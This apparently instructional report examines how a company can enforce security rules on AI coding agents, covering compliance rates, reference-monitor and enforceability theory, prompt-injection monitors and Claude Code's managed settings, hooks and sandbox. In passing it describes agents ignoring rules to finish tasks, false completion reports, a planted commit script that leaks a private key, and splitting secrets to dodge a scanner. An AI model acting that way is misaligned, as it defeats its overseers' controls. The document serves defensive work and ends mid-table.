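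Outdated files may be a greater risk. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instructions file in about 90% of choices after the project's code had changed. Adding one sentence shifted most of those choices to match the code. Agents can therefore follow a file closely, even when it is wrong, if nothing in the task conflicts with it.

### How many breaches to expect

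Larkfield can turn a compliance rate into a forecast with two formulas. If an agent follows a rule with probability p each time the rule matters, then over N such occasions:

- the expected number of breaches is N × (1 − p)
- the chance of at least one breach is 1 − pᴺ, if the occasions are independent

N is the number of occasions when the rule applies. Under Rule 3, for example, it excludes sessions where the agent installs nothing. Suppose Larkfield's agents install packages on 2,000 occasions a year.

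| Compliance per occasion | Expected breaches per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 440 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 20 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 86% |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 18% |

The 78% in the top row is Opus 5's best result with the marker comment, and the other rates are assumptions. Agents may follow a security rule more often than a rule about a pointless comment, partly because their training may already discourage some breaches. But to keep the chance of any breach in a year below 5%, Larkfield would need an agent that breaks the rule less than once in about 39,000 occasions.

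Small tests cannot establish such a rate. Larkfield would need about 3,000 occasions in a row without a breach even to be 95% confident that the breach rate is below one in a thousand. The security experiments were all far smaller than that.

The formula for the expected number of breaches needs only the average rate, but the formula for the chance of at least one breach also assumes that breaches are independent, meaning that one breach makes another neither more nor less likely. The results from real projects give good reason to doubt that assumption. Agents followed most instructions either always or never, which suggests that compliance depends largely on the instruction and its setting, and much less on chance in each session.

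Suppose agents follow rules 60% of the time on average. If each occasion were independent, the chance of no breach in ten occasions would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If instead agents always followed 60% of rules and never followed the other 40%, a rule picked at random would have a 60% chance of no breach and a 40% chance of ten breaches. The expected number of breaches is four in both cases, but the risk is very different.

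Breaches can also share a cause. If a private file stops the harness from loading Larkfield's rules on one laptop, every session on that laptop is at risk. A change of model affects all laptops at once, and malicious text in a popular package's documentation can reach every agent that reads it. Codex CLI's 11 wrong completion reports came from only four projects, because later steps built on the mistake in the first. Larkfield should therefore expect breaches in clusters. A long record without breaches under one set of conditions is weaker evidence about what will happen after the next change than it would be if breaches were independent, as the formula assumes.

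### Would better models close the gap?

There is good evidence that compliance depends on the model. With the same harness and the same rule, Opus 5 complied more often than Sonnet 5 under every wording, and its results varied by 14 points across wordings, compared with 54 for Sonnet 5. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs without help, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 4%. In Dhuri's experiment, the agents with Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol sent no forbidden requests behind the gate.

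In McMillan's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 added the marker comment to 82% of functions, compared with 54.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Opus 4.7 ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different settings, so the improvement may not come from the model. Opus 4.7 also asked a question instead of writing code in 18 of 100 trials with an instructions file. Opus 4.6 scored 12.8 points below Sonnet 4.6 with the same file and the same version of Claude Code, although Opus 4.6 was the more capable model.

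Yang and colleagues go further and argue that greater capability can make some violations more likely, because a stronger model is better at finishing its task and a rule that requires it to stop conflicts with that. They note that GPT-5.5, the strongest of their four models, never withdrew a banned contribution, while GPT-5.3-Codex in the same harness did so twice in 30 runs. That difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 was also the only model that ever refused when the ban was in its instructions file, in 3 of 30 runs. Capability did not bring reliable refusal, but the results do not show that it made refusal less likely.

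Whether better models will break fewer rules therefore depends largely on why agents break them. Better models should overlook or misread rules less often. Greater skill may not help if an agent has read the rule and continues because it has learned to complete tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that vendors could train models to treat a justified refusal as a success, but they did not test this. Even a model that follows instructions more faithfully depends on the quality of those instructions, as the Codex CLI result shows.

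Better compliance may not reduce the number of breaches either. If a new model halves the breach rate per session and Larkfield's developers then run three times as many sessions, the number of breaches rises by half.

The model can also change without the organisation deciding to change it. Dhuri had planned to test Codex CLI with gpt-5.6-sol but started it without naming a model, so it used its default at the time, gpt-6.1-sol. A company that measures compliance this way would have to record which model it tested and repeat the measurement when the default changes.

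## Which security rules can software enforce?

The measured compliance rates are too low for Larkfield to rely on written rules alone, so it needs mechanisms that enforce those rules whatever the model requests. Whether a mechanism can enforce a rule depends on how the mechanism is built and what the rule says. Computer scientists studied both factors long before coding agents existed, and much of their work applies to these agents.

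### Three demands on a monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, on which some of them could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel that assumed one of these users might be malicious. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three demands:

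- **Always invoked.** No attempt reaches its target without passing the check.
- **Protected from tampering.** The programs under control cannot change the check.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

A coding agent can also write and run programs, and the mechanisms around it often fail one of these requirements. A hook, for example, is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call. If the agent writes a script and then requests `python fix.py`, the hook receives that command but no record of the files and network addresses the script opens, so the hook is not always invoked. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this gap by running the whole agent in a virtual machine and placing the monitor at its edge. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all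 reach the monitor as file and network operations.

Programming errors can create the same gap. In March 2026 the security firm Adversa AI disclosed that Claude Code skipped users' refusal rules when a command contained more than 50 subcommands, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author works for a company that sells agent security.

Larkfield's password check in the project folder failed the requirement for protection from tampering because the agent could edit it. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode fails the requirement for verification. Resilient Cyber makes this point about such classifiers in general, and it holds despite the author's commercial interest, because nobody can check every input that a language model might misjudge. Anderson also warned against treating tests as proof, since a system's security remains unknown even when a team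 of hired attackers finds no flaw.

The reference monitor also requires the system to identify every user correctly. An agent that runs under a developer's account violates this requirement. The production database receives the same login for both, so it cannot apply different rules to the developer and her agent until Larkfield gives the agent its own account.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

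Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that observe each step of a program just before it happens and can stop the program. They have no information about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens.

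The formal definition is short. Let a run be a sequence of steps, and let P be the set of runs that a rule allows. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any further steps τ at all, also form a run outside P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[1..i]τ ∉ P

Every breach happens at a specific step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The monitor must therefore stop the program just before that step.

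Schneider's first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read" and "has read", and it blocks sending in the second. A Larkfield version might bar an agent from opening network connections once it has read the customer table. Many access rules work this way, including those that depend on what the agent did earlier.

Suppose Larkfield adds the rule "Delete every temporary copy you make of production data." An agent copies the appointments table at step 10 and moves on to other work. At step 11, or even step 500, it has not broken the rule, because it could still delete the copy later. No step is certain to be the breach, so there is no point at which the monitor should act. Stopping the agent would make things worse, because the copy would then stay where it is.

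A stricter rule that lets the agent only query or delete a copy after making it would help a little. Schneider describes a similar rule, under which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except provide the service. The monitor can enforce these restrictions, but it cannot make the seller provide the service or stop Larkfield's agent from ending its session with the copy still in place.

Adding a deadline, such as "delete every copy within an hour", turns the rule into a safety property, because the breach now happens at a definite moment. The monitor still cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three minutes after a failed attempt by refusing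 the login, but it cannot enforce a requirement to answer every request within three minutes.

A monitor cannot enforce rules about what information reveals, for a different reason. It observes only the current run, but whether an output leaks something depends on what the program would have written for other people. Suppose an agent reads a patient's record and then writes "invoice failed, code 7" to a log. If the code appears for all kinds of patients, the line reveals nothing about this one. If it appears only for patients who had a particular treatment, the line reveals the treatment. The log entry is identical in both cases, so the monitor cannot distinguish them. Schneider notes that mechanisms that claim to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule, for example that nobody may write to the log after reading a record.

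### Monitors that hold or change actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as stop the program. They judged a monitor by whether it is sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of runs that already obey the rule.

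One example is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit entry. This is not a safety property, since the entry could always come later. A monitor can still enforce it by holding each action back while reporting to the program that the action succeeded. When the program writes the audit entry, the monitor releases all the held actions together. If the program never writes it, none of them take effect. Databases treat a group of changes in much the same way, applying all of them or none.

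The method fails when an action needs a response from outside. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. An agent that calls a payment service needs the real response before it can continue.

Hempel and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for coding agents. In their example, a web page tells the agent to set up a script that will run on every commit. Such scripts are common in legitimate projects. The monitor holds the file in a separate layer and lets the agent carry on, without yet ruling on the script. When the agent commits its work, the script runs and tries to send out the developer's private key. The monitor refuses that request, and a separate decision-maker, by default a language model but optionally a person, then discards the script.

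They tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. The monitor reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 82.7% without it. When the monitor instead refused everything its policy could not clearly approve, attacks were about as rare, but agents completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding an action until more evidence arrives, rather than refusing it, can therefore let agents complete many more legitimate tasks. The monitor guarantees that no action takes effect before a decision, but the decision on a held action may be wrong because a model usually makes it.

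When an agent's action is irreversible and cannot wait, the monitor can only allow or refuse it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a version of Schneider's result for this case. A gate that must decide before each tool call can enforce a rule without blocking legitimate work only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can keep track of the relevant history. In Ray's example of an email and payments assistant, the gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access, because it can add up the transfers and record that access was withdrawn.

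A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is also a safety property, since each breach happens at a definite step. But it is hard to decide whether a text contains personal data. In Ray's account, a judge that sometimes errs makes this decision, so the gate can apply the rule consistently and still get cases wrong.

How well a gate enforces a rule depends on the information it receives as well as on how it decides. *Tether* (2026) contains a rule against uploading a file that the agent copied from a sensitive one. The rule is exact when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, because each call then identifies the operation. With a general shell tool, the gate receives only the text of a command, so the rule becomes an approximation. Schneider had already warned that a ban on sending requires identifying every way of sending, including ways "buried deep within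 the bowels of the target".

### How many written rules have a matching control?

The theory does not cover how common each kind of rule is in the files that developers write. Yan measured this for Claude Code. On 14 August 2026, Yan searched GitHub for files named CLAUDE.md, examined 647 repositories (projects' stores of code) and kept 481 that met conditions such as a minimum length and English text. A program extracted every line or sentence containing a word such as "must", "never" or "only", for a total of 4,661 segments.

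Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether ignoring each segment could cause a security or privacy harm and, if so, whether Claude Code has a built-in control that enforces it. Yan counted only controls that a developer can set up without writing code, chiefly permission rules and sandbox settings, so hooks did not qualify. The control had to cover the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who must approve it. Controls that also blocked many safe actions did not count.

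The model classed 870 segments as security rules and found a match for 144 of them, or 16.6%. To check the model's labels, two security practitioners independently labelled the same 180 segments without seeing its answers. The sample contained 60 segments that the model had classed as unrelated to security, 60 security rules without a match and 60 with one. The full groups differ in size, so Yan weighted each label by the number of segments it represented, from 2.4 in the smallest group to about 63 in the largest.

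The practitioners agreed on whether a control matched for 111 of the 115 segments that both considered security rules, but they agreed less often on what counts as a security rule. Both followed the same written guide, so their agreement shows that others could repeat the labelling, but it is little evidence that the guide's distinctions are correct.

| Standard for a match | Who judged | Share of security rules with a match |
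|---|---|---|
| Loosest: uncertain cases count | Language model, all 870 rules | 16.6% |
| Loose: a control can target the command, path or domain | One practitioner, weighted sample | 14.3% |
| Strict: a control covers the whole rule | Two practitioners, disagreements resolved | 4.4% (95% interval 2.6–6.7%) |

The drop to 4.4% follows roughly from Yan's error rates. Only about a third of the model's 144 matches were correct, which leaves about 50. The model also missed about a third of the real security rules, so the total is closer to 1,160 than to 870. Fifty out of 1,160 is a little over 4%.

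The model's usual mistake was to notice a command or file path that a permission rule could block and ignore the rest of the sentence. Yan sorts these false matches into four kinds:

- **Conditions.** A project allows `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, only when it is making a release. A permission rule can refuse the command or ask a person about it, but it does so every time.
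- **Content.** "Never commit secrets" depends on what is in the files, and permission rules do not inspect that.
- **Meaning or system state.** One project lets its server code read a certain field but never change it. A rule about file paths cannot express this.
- **Data flow.** Another project allows only calls to a language model's service to leave the network. A list of permitted addresses does not express that, since an address may accept other traffic as well.

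By contrast, "do not run rails credentials" has an exact match, because a permission rule can refuse that command. A rule's wording gives little hint of whether it has such a match. By the model's count, 23% of rules that start with "never" had a match, as did 11% of those with "only", with wide margins of error.

These percentages come from files found through GitHub's search, which returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. Of the repositories, 58% had no stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. The word search also missed about a third of the security rules in a check of 50 complete files. Yan then ran the model on a second collection of CLAUDE.md files and found matches for 25.1% of the rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand. The study covers only Claude Code's controls as documented in mid-August 2026, and it did not examine whether any project had switched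 them on.

Teams can enforce some rules that have no built-in match by writing their own checks. The model put 446 of the 870 rules (51.3%) in this group, meaning that added code could give a clear yes or no. Another 181 would need judgement in each case, and 99 depended on information that the harness does not have, such as whether someone had approved an action. No person verified this split, and Yan warns against reading it as the share of the gap that code could close. It still suggests that custom checks could cover more rules than the built-in controls do, though teams would have to turn the written rules into code.

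### Sorting Larkfield's six rules

For each of Larkfield's rules, the table lists the information a monitor would need, whether the monitor can get it, and the closest rule that software could enforce.

| Rule | What a monitor must observe | Can it? | Nearest enforceable approximation | Errors of the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never commit secrets | The content of each commit, and whether any text in it grants access | Content yes, meaning only in part | Refuse commits that contain known key formats or Larkfield's current passwords | Blocks dummy keys in tests. Misses unfamiliar or disguised passwords |
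| 2. Never delete production data without an approved request | The effect of each command, and the state of the request | Only with a link to the ticket system | Give agents' accounts no right to delete, and let a person carry out approved deletions | Blocks approved deletions by agents. Misses overwritten data and use of other accounts |
| 3. Install packages only from the approved registry | The source of every download | Yes, if all traffic passes the monitor | Block all network addresses except a short approved list | Blocks harmless downloads. Misses package code copied from a permitted site |
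| 4. Keep customers' personal data out of prompts and logs | Every prompt and log entry, and whether it concerns a customer | Content yes, meaning only in part | Deny agents access to tables of customer data | Blocks harmless queries, such as a count of invoices. Misses data that a developer pastes in |
| 5. Someone other than the author approves every production change | Who gave the agent the task, who approved, and every route to production | Yes, if accounts map to people | Refuse changes until a second person's account approves | Blocks urgent fixes when nobody else is available. Misses approval without reading |
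| 6. Use only approved models and MCP servers | The models and servers that each harness connects to | Yes, for harnesses that Larkfield manages | Allow connections only to listed models and servers | Blocks useful new servers. Misses a listed server whose behaviour has changed |

Software can come closest to exact enforcement with rules 3 and 6, because they concern names and addresses, which a program can compare with a list. These rules need little interpretation, though configuring the lists in a product is a separate matter.

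Checking Rule 2 requires information from another system. A monitor might look for a ticket number in the agent's command, but the agent could write any number there, including one supplied by an attacker in text the agent has read. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more context allows more precise rules but makes them depend on content that an attacker can write. Larkfield's monitor should therefore query the ticket system directly. It would also have to compare the request, perhaps "remove test bookings from March", with the deletion command, which is why the table lists a person as the fallback.

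Software checks Rule 5 by comparing the author of a change with its approver, and the result depends on which account submits the change. If the agent has its own account, the code host records the agent as the author and may accept an approval from the developer who gave it the task. Larkfield therefore has to record which person is responsible for each agent account and compare that person with the approver.

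Rule 4 is the hardest to enforce because the text that must stay out of the prompt is often the output that the agent needs for its task. The monitor by Hempel and colleagues does not help, because it treats the connection to the model's vendor as trusted, and rule 4 restricts what the vendor receives. The monitor is designed to protect against outsiders who try to steer the agent.

### Choosing which errors to accept

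Each approximation in the table makes two kinds of error, and Larkfield can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. Under Schneider's theory, any stricter safety property can replace the intended rule, since a run that obeys the stricter property also obeys the rule. The strictest such property forbids everything, which is secure but prevents any useful work.

For rules that depend on a judge, the trade-off can be quantified. As an example with invented figures, suppose Larkfield's agents make 10,000 commits a year, 20 of which contain a real secret, and a scanner has two settings.

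| Setting | Secrets missed | Clean commits blocked | Leaks per year | Wrong blocks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 1% | 4 | about 100 |
| Strict | 5% | 8% | 1 | about 800 |

The strict setting prevents three more leaks but causes about 700 more interruptions. That may be worthwhile for the production database's password but not for a key that opens only a test system.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to this choice. For a given rate of misses, no combination of checks that uses the same information can reduce the rate of wrong blocks below a certain minimum. Better information can lower that minimum. For example, if the scanner has a list of Larkfield's actual passwords, in a protected form, it can recognise one that looks like an ordinary word without becoming stricter about other words.

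These rates are harder to measure in advance for agents than for a fixed program. Larkfield could run a scanner over last year's commits and count its errors, but no gate was blocking the agents that made those commits. Ray shows that such records may not predict what happens once a gate is in place, because a refusal changes the agent's next request. An agent whose commit fails might remove the password, or split it into two strings that the scanner does not recognise.

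Checks on single steps also miss breaches that result from several permitted steps. An agent might read a patient's name, save it in a working file and later copy that file into a log, and no single command would look like a breach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for making agents safe, rates run-time monitoring as the most practical approach but finds that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

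Enforcement can improve an agent's task success as well as its safety. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a test in which small checks on tool calls and database contents improved both, because the blocked action would have silently corrupted data that the task needed. The effect probably depends on the rule, since a refusal that stops a legitimate step leaves the agent unable to continue.

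Larkfield can combine several controls without one undermining another, because Schneider's result implies that monitors used together enforce all of their rules. However, each added control can wrongly block more sessions. If six controls each wrongly stopped 2% of sessions, independently of one another, about 11% of sessions would be wrongly stopped by at least one.

Asking a person instead of refusing would avoid many of these stops, but the rule would then depend on that person's attention. According to Anthropic figures cited by Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of permission requests. Some of those approvals are surely correct, since most requests are harmless, but a developer who says yes that often may not notice the one deletion that no approved request covers.

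## What can administrators enforce inside the coding agent?

Larkfield's approximations need a program to apply them, and the nearest candidate is the harness, which carries out every tool call and so can refuse one. Vendors provide settings for this, and an administrator can lock many of them for a whole company. Each vendor's settings work only in its own product, and vendors document gaps in what the settings cover. Anthropic's pages on Claude Code, mostly in versions from October to December 2026, are detailed enough to trace a policy from the administrator's file to a refused command.

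### Which setting takes precedence

Claude Code reads settings from five places. A developer has a user file for all her projects and a local file for a single project. Her team shares a project file through the repository, and she can pass more settings on the command line when she starts a session. The administrator provides the fifth set, called managed settings.

When a setting has different values in different places, managed settings take precedence, followed by the command line, the two project-level files, and then the user file. As of 29 November 2026, a few keys are exceptions, and a developer's stricter value still applies. For example, a developer can lower the cap on the model's effort but not raise it.

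For most lists, Claude Code combines the entries from every place they are set. If Larkfield's managed settings name ten commands that may run without a prompt, a developer can add an eleventh in her own settings file. Adding to a list of refused commands does no harm, since each addition makes the policy stricter. The administrator can stop developers from extending a list of permissions by switching on a lock, which Claude Code reads only from managed settings.

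| Lock | What Claude Code does when it is on |
|---|---|
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Ignores permission rules from developers' and projects' files |
| `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Runs only hooks from the administrator, including those in plugins the administrator forces on |
| `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | Uses only the administrator's list of permitted MCP servers |
| `allowManagedDomainsOnly` | Lets sandboxed commands reach only network addresses on the administrator's list, without offering a prompt for others |
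| `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` | Honours only the administrator's exceptions to a ban on reading files |

The first lock can also remove protection, because it makes Claude Code ignore refusals as well as permissions in project files. If the invoicing team has its own rule against reading a folder of real invoices, that rule stops working until the administrator copies it into the managed settings.

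Some managed keys are less strict than their names suggest. For example, `model` sets only the model a session starts with, and a developer can switch to another. The `availableModels` key restricts which models developers can choose.

### How Claude Code evaluates permission rules

A permission rule names a tool and usually a pattern, as in `Bash(npm test *)`, where Bash is the tool for shell commands. Claude Code compares each call with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. Suppose Larkfield denies `Bash(psql *)`, which covers the usual command for opening its database, and allows `Bash(psql --version)`, which only prints the program's version. Claude Code still refuses `psql --version`, because it checks the deny rule first. To allow an exception, an administrator has to narrow the deny rule.

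The agent often chains several commands in one call. Claude Code splits the chain and checks each command against the rules. It blocks the whole call if any command matches a deny rule, and an allow rule takes effect only if every command in the chain is permitted.

A deny rule for a whole tool is stronger than one with a pattern. If a deny rule names plain `WebFetch`, the tool for reading web pages, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's input. If the rule includes a pattern, the tool stays available and the harness refuses matching calls.

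If no rule matches an action, the permission mode usually determines what happens. Claude Code's modes include manual mode, auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions, `dontAsk`, which blocks anything that would otherwise need a prompt, and `bypassPermissions`, which skips prompts. Anthropic reserves `bypassPermissions` for isolated environments. Administrators can disable `bypassPermissions` and auto mode in managed settings.

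For rule 1, on secrets, Larkfield could deny reads of `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. As of 25 November 2026, such a deny rule covers Claude Code's own file tools and common shell commands that name the file, but not programs that open the file themselves.

Permission rules for shell commands share this limit because they match only the command's text. Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and directs administrators who need one to operating-system restrictions on files and network addresses.

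### Hooks

An administrator can write hooks for those of Larkfield's rules that depend on facts no pattern can express. Before a tool call, the harness sends the hook the tool's name and input. For rule 1, a hook could search the files in each commit for known key formats. For rule 2, on deleting production data, it could check the ticket system for an approved request.

The hook can return its decision as structured output or as an exit code, the number that every program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call. Code 0 without output leaves the decision to the permission rules. Any other code normally counts as a fault in the hook, and the call goes ahead. A script that returns 1, the usual code for failure, therefore does not block a forbidden command, as Anthropic warns in its hooks reference of 7 November 2026.

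Deny and ask rules still apply when a hook approves a call, so a developer's own hook cannot loosen the administrator's deny rules. A hook's refusal takes effect even if an allow rule matches, and developers cannot switch off hooks that come from managed settings.

In Claude Code, a hook can run a script on the laptop, send the call to a web address, or ask a model whether to allow the call. Larkfield could use a web address to keep its check on a company server that the agent has no rights to change. A model, like the classifier, may answer wrongly.

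By default, a hook that crashes, times out or fails to start does not block the tool call, so a mistyped file path can quietly disable a security check. Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on hooks that run a script or contact a web address. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script missing and asking for a harmless command, which Claude Code should refuse. If Larkfield uses this setting on hooks that contact its company server, an outage of that server stops the affected tool calls for every developer.

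Each hook can also have an `if` filter that controls whether the hook runs for a given command. Anthropic calls this filter "best-effort" and recommends permission rules over hooks for blocking commands outright. Larkfield could omit the filter and have the script check every shell command, which would add a short delay each time.

### The sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox restricts each shell command and every process it starts, however the agent wrote the command. According to Anthropic's page of 21 October 2026, the sandbox is off by default and works on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, but not natively on Windows.

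By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. It cannot reach any network address without approval. Reading is much less restricted. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (June 2026 version) notes that a sandboxed command can still read credential files in the developer's home folder unless someone adds them to a list of forbidden paths.

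Anthropic publishes a three-line configuration that makes the sandbox compulsory. Larkfield can add two network settings to enforce rule 3, which allows packages only from its approved registry:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["packages.larkfield.example"],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
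    }
  }
}
```

The second key, `failIfUnavailable`, stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox cannot run. Without it, commands run outside the sandbox when, for example, a required Linux package is missing. The third key prevents the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. The network settings make installs from a public registry fail by blocking the process's connection to it.

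Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) explains why the sandbox limits both files and network addresses. An agent that has followed malicious instructions could send out the developer's keys if it had open network access. If it could write anywhere, it could change files to escape the sandbox.

The sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude Code's own file and web tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, and the harness checks the built-in tools against permission rules instead. The list of permitted addresses in the example therefore does not restrict `WebFetch`, which needs separate rules. Anthropic suggests running the whole harness in a container (an isolated environment on the same machine) or a virtual machine to isolate all of these components together.

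Some ordinary work fails inside the sandbox. Docker does not work there, and on macOS neither does Git over SSH. Most database programs cannot connect even to a permitted address, because they do not use the sandbox's network relay. This is partly an advantage for rule 2, because it stops an agent from deleting production data through those programs.

An administrator can exempt particular commands, but an exempted command runs with all the developer's access. Anthropic's example for a database script pairs the exemption with an ask rule, so a person approves each run. Larkfield would have to decide whether agents need that database access.

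Since version 2.1.285, the compulsory configuration also makes Claude Code ignore any repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. But most of these settings have no lock against changes in the developer's own user file, so she can still add exemptions there. Larkfield can force the sandbox on for everyone but can't lock every detail of its boundary through managed settings.

### Rule 6 as a configuration

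Rule 6 allows only approved models and MCP servers. Suppose Larkfield has approved two of Anthropic's model families and one MCP server, which gives agents access to its ticket system. The managed settings would contain:

```json
{
  "availableModels": ["sonnet", "opus"],
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://tickets.larkfield.example/mcp" }
  ]
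}
```

The first line limits the models a developer can choose. Claude Code does not combine this list with the developer's own, so it needs no lock. The last entry identifies the approved server by its address, and the lock above it makes Claude Code ignore any servers that developers permit in their own files.

The lock works only if a managed source also supplies the list of approved servers. Without that list, Claude Code loads every server that a separate list of forbidden servers does not block. An administrator who tests only the approved server would miss this mistake, so the test should include a server that Larkfield has not approved.

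Another key, `allowedProviders`, restricts which services Claude Code may use to reach a model. This matters for rule 4 because Larkfield's agreement on patient data may cover some of these services but not others.

The configuration applies only to Claude Code. If some developers also use other assistants such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor, or write their own program that queries a model, Larkfield has to apply rule 6 there separately or block unapproved services on its network.

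### How the policy reaches the laptop

An administrator can deliver managed settings to Claude Code in several ways. The table lists the sources in order of rank.

| Source | Where the policy is | Who could alter it on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Anthropic's servers or a company gateway, with a copy on the laptop | The developer can edit the copy, but the next successful fetch replaces it |
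| Operating-system policy | The managed preferences of macOS or the machine-wide registry of Windows | Only someone with administrator rights |
| File | A system folder such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux | Only someone with administrator rights |
| User registry (Windows) | The developer's own part of the registry | The developer |

Only the first three are suitable for enforcement. Anthropic describes the last as a convenience default because developers can write to it without special rights.

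Server delivery is the easiest to set up because it needs no device management software. But as of 24 November 2026, Anthropic calls it "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The policy comes from a server, but the program that applies it runs on the developer's machine. On a company-managed laptop, the operating system can stop ordinary users from changing the settings file. Many developers are administrators of their own laptops, however, and can change it anyway. Device management software can then only restore the file at intervals.

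Neither route reaches every session. Sessions that run on Anthropic's cloud machines do not read files on a laptop, and sessions that reach the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock do not fetch settings from Anthropic's server. A company whose developers use both kinds of session would need both routes.

Using both can disable part of the policy. By default, Claude Code applies only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting. It ignores the others without a warning, except for a few keys such as the locks on MCP servers and network addresses. Suppose Larkfield has its complete policy in a file on each laptop, and a manager adds one announcement to the server settings. On every laptop that receives the announcement, Claude Code now ignores most of the file, including its deny rules. The `/status` command shows which source is in use and which ones were skipped.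 Since version 2.1.242, administrators can also set Claude Code to merge the sources.

Claude Code fetches server settings when it starts and every hour after that, so changes do not reach running sessions immediately. If Larkfield learns at 10:00 that an MCP server is malicious and forbids it, a session that fetched its settings at 9:59 may not receive the ban until 10:59. Some settings, such as the default model, take effect only when Claude Code next starts.

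A hook delivered from the server needs the developer's consent in an interactive session, because it runs commands with her access. Claude Code shows her what the policy would run and exits if she refuses. This protects her from a compromised administrator account, but a new security hook doesn't run until she responds.

### When the policy cannot be read

A control fails open if the agent carries on without it after a fault, and fails closed if the agent stops. Claude Code's controls can fail either way, depending on the fault.

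| Fault | What Claude Code does by default | Setting that makes it stricter |
|---|---|---|
| The policy file is not valid JSON | Does not start, even if another source has a valid policy | None needed |
| The operating system denies access to the file, and no other administrator source supplies a policy | Starts without the policy and notes the failure in `/status` | None documented |
| A lock has a value that makes no sense | Treats most locks as switched on | None needed |
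| The list of refused commands cannot be interpreted | Also withholds the permissions listed beside it | None needed |
| The server does not respond, and the laptop has an earlier copy | Uses the copy and warns the developer | `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`: exits |
| The server does not respond, and there is no earlier copy | Continues without the server's policy and warns the developer | `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`: exits |
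| A hook crashes or times out | Usually lets the call continue to the permission rules | `onFailure: "block"`: refuses the call |
| The sandbox cannot start | Runs commands without it | `failIfUnavailable`: exits |

The problem in the second row is easy to miss. If Larkfield's device management software installs the policy file with access rights that stop developers' accounts from reading it, their sessions start as if the file did not exist. A check would reveal this only if it were run from a developer's account, not an administrator's.

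Failing closed also has a drawback, because a missing bracket in a policy file would stop Claude Code on every laptop that receives it. Anthropic's documentation describes how to avoid this by installing the file on one machine, checking it with `/status`, and only then sending it to the rest.

The stricter way to handle an invalid setting is not always obvious. Claude Code drops an invalid managed value of `disableAllHooks`, because treating it as "on" would turn off the administrator's own security hooks. It also drops an invalid `failIfUnavailable`, so that an unreadable value never stops sessions across a whole company.

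For the server rows, stopping may disrupt little work. Claude Code fetches its settings from the same Anthropic address that most of these sessions use to reach the model, so the agent probably couldn't work anyway when that address is unreachable. If Larkfield puts `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` in a file on each laptop, the setting also prevents a session from running briefly without the policy on first use.

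### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex keeps administrators' binding constraints in `requirements.toml`. A second file, `managed_config.toml`, contains starting values that users may change during a session, according to Vaughan's independent guide, *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup* (2026). Claude Code's managed settings combine binding constraints, such as `availableModels`, with starting values, such as `model`.

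The Codex details below come largely from Vaughan's guides of March to May 2026, which are older than Anthropic's pages, and may no longer match the current version of Codex.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
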